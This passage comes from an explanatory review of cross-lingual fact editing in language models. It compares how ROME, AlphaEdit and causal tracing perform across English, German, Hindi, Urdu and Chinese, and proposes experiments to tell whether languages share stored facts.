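The vectors $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the English and Hindi keys, and $C$ is ROME's summary of ordinary keys. An $\alpha$ of 1 means the whole change reaches the Hindi name, and 0 means none of it does.

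Even if it all arrived, it might point in the wrong direction. Verma and colleagues split the Hindi change into a part along the English one and a part perpendicular to it, $r_2 = \gamma r_1 + r_\perp$. The squared gap between what Hindi needs and what it receives is then

$$\frac{\|r_2 - \alpha r_1\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2} = (\gamma - \alpha)^2 + \frac{\|r_\perp\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}$$

For German at layer 20 of Llama, the average values are $\alpha = 0.212$, $\gamma = 0.470$ and $\|r_\perp\|/\|r_1\| = 0.913$. These give about 0.07 for the part of the gap along the English change and 0.83 for the perpendicular part, so nearly all of the gap is a difference in direction.

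Verma and colleagues also trained Llama to give matching internal vectors to parallel facts in different languages, then repeated the ROME edits. The table shows ROME's results before and after this alignment, and AlphaEdit's results before alignment for comparison. An edit counts as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one.

| Language | $\alpha$ | Perpendicular part | ROME success | AlphaEdit success |
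|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 0 | 50.8% before | 97.0% |
| German | 0.212 → 0.858 | 0.913 → 0.861 | 72.6% → 61.2% | 89.6% |
| Hindi | 0.025 → 0.618 | 0.901 → 0.952 | 49.6% → 50.2% | 58.7% |
| Urdu | 0.015 → 0.517 | 0.882 → 0.941 | 46.7% → 59.2% | 54.1% |
| Chinese | 0.086 → 0.579 | 0.966 → 0.960 | 33.6% → 39.5% | 57.9% |

With alignment, the edits reached names in the other languages much better, but success clearly rose only in Urdu and Chinese, and it fell in German. Verma and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle is the perpendicular part, which an edit based only on English can't supply.

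However, the perpendicular part doesn't explain the differences between languages. Before alignment, it was slightly larger for German than for Hindi or Urdu, yet edits carried over to German far better. ROME did better in German than in English, where the edit itself succeeded only about half the time. The gap also correlated only weakly with the loss from not editing directly in the target language (0.11 to 0.22).

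One reason may be that many changes can produce the same answer. The measure compares the English edit with one change that worked in German, not with the nearest change that would have worked. Each target vector comes from a separate search, and Verma and colleagues partly attribute the differences to how the search proceeds in each language. Taking the same measurement on two English wordings of a fact would help show how much of the perpendicular part is due to language.

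Verma and colleagues also tried to predict $r_2$ from $r_1$. The English change explained less than 4% of the variation across facts in the target language's change, although the German values in the table imply a cosine of about 0.46 between the two. Edits may therefore push partly in a direction common to all facts, with little that is specific to any one fact. But they tried only three kinds of predictor, and others might have found a stronger relationship. They say their results do not rule out representations shared between languages.

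### Where tracing points and where edits work

These studies all edit a location that the researchers chose, which may not be where the model stores the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* compared the two locations for 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. The researchers ran causal tracing on each fact, then used ROME to write a false answer at different layers and measured how much each edit raised that answer's probability, as a fraction of the maximum possible rise.

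Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the usual targets for editing. Yet ROME achieved 99% of the possible rise at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers tracing effect and edit success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

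When nearly every edit succeeds, tracing has little variation left to predict. The researchers therefore also tested other changes, such as erasing and strengthening facts, using four editing methods. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

In a follow-up test of edits across languages, Verma and colleagues chose the best of seven layers separately for each of 82 facts. The perpendicular part shrank by 0.09 to 0.14 but remained between 0.77 and 0.80. The best layer varied widely between facts, so editing the wrong layer may explain some of the mismatch, but not most of it.

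### Success without reaching the store

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* suggests that an edit can override a fact stored in another layer. Suppose the stored fact adds 6 to the score of "Dublin", and an edit elsewhere adds 9 to the score of "Cork". The model now answers "Cork", but the link between Ireland and Dublin is still in its weights. If a different wording or language triggers the stored fact but not the edit, the model answers "Dublin" again.

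The cache used by Zhang and colleagues is clearly an example of this, because it never changes the model's weights. Their method gave the new answer about 95% of the time across 12 languages while leaving every old fact in place. Success in many languages therefore doesn't show that a fact is stored in a single location. A model could store 12 copies of a fact and still pass every query through the same layer, where one well-chosen vector could override them all.

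If the model still outputs "Dublin" after an edit to one set of neurons, we also can't safely conclude that another set holds the fact, because the edit may have been too weak to overcome the rest of the network.

### Failure to reach the other language's answer

An English edit can also change a store that both languages share and still fail the French test. Suppose an experimenter edits the model to place the Louvre in London. An English-only search looks for a vector that makes "London" more likely, but the French answer is "Londres". If the vector promotes the English word rather than the city, later layers may not translate it. In the *PolyFact* study, OLMo 2 similarly retrieved "London" but not "Londres".

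Zhang and colleagues found signs that how well an edit works across languages depends on its distance from the output. Editing only layer 12 of Llama 3.1 gave an average score of 73.4 for English and Chinese, while editing only the last layer gave 33.4. They suggest that a single vector so close to the output can't produce the right words in both languages. If the same change is made earlier, later layers can turn it into different words for each language.

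The edit may also fail before it reaches anywhere the fact is stored. In the study by Verma and colleagues, only 2.5% of the English change appeared at the subject's name in Hindi, so a low success rate in Hindi is almost no evidence about whether the two languages share the fact.

### Outcomes that would separate the views

A better experiment would use facts that a model answers correctly in both languages, edit the weights of a small set of neurons using only English queries, and record the log odds of the old and new French answers separately. If the old answer, "Dublin", became much less likely in French but the new one, "Cork", did not appear, the edit would have reached something the languages share, and the failure would probably lie in producing the new word.

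The test would need two controls. Editing Norway's capital instead would show how much any edit about capitals changes the French answer. Asking in English about "the Emerald Isle" would show how well the Ireland edit carries over to another name in the same language. If the edit carried over to "the Emerald Isle" no better than to "Irlande", the obstacle would be the change of name rather than the change of language.

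The experimenter could then suppress the edited neurons entirely, in both languages, and also ask about other facts such as Ireland's currency:

| Result of suppressing the edited neurons | View it favours |
|---|---|
| "Dublin" returns in both languages | The model also holds the fact elsewhere, in an interchangeable set or in a store that the edit had overridden |
| English loses the capital but keeps the currency, and French keeps "Dublin" | Each language has its own copy |
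| Both languages lose the capital and the currency | The neurons give access to facts about Ireland |
| Both languages lose the capital but keep the currency and the capitals of other countries | One small set holds this fact for both languages |
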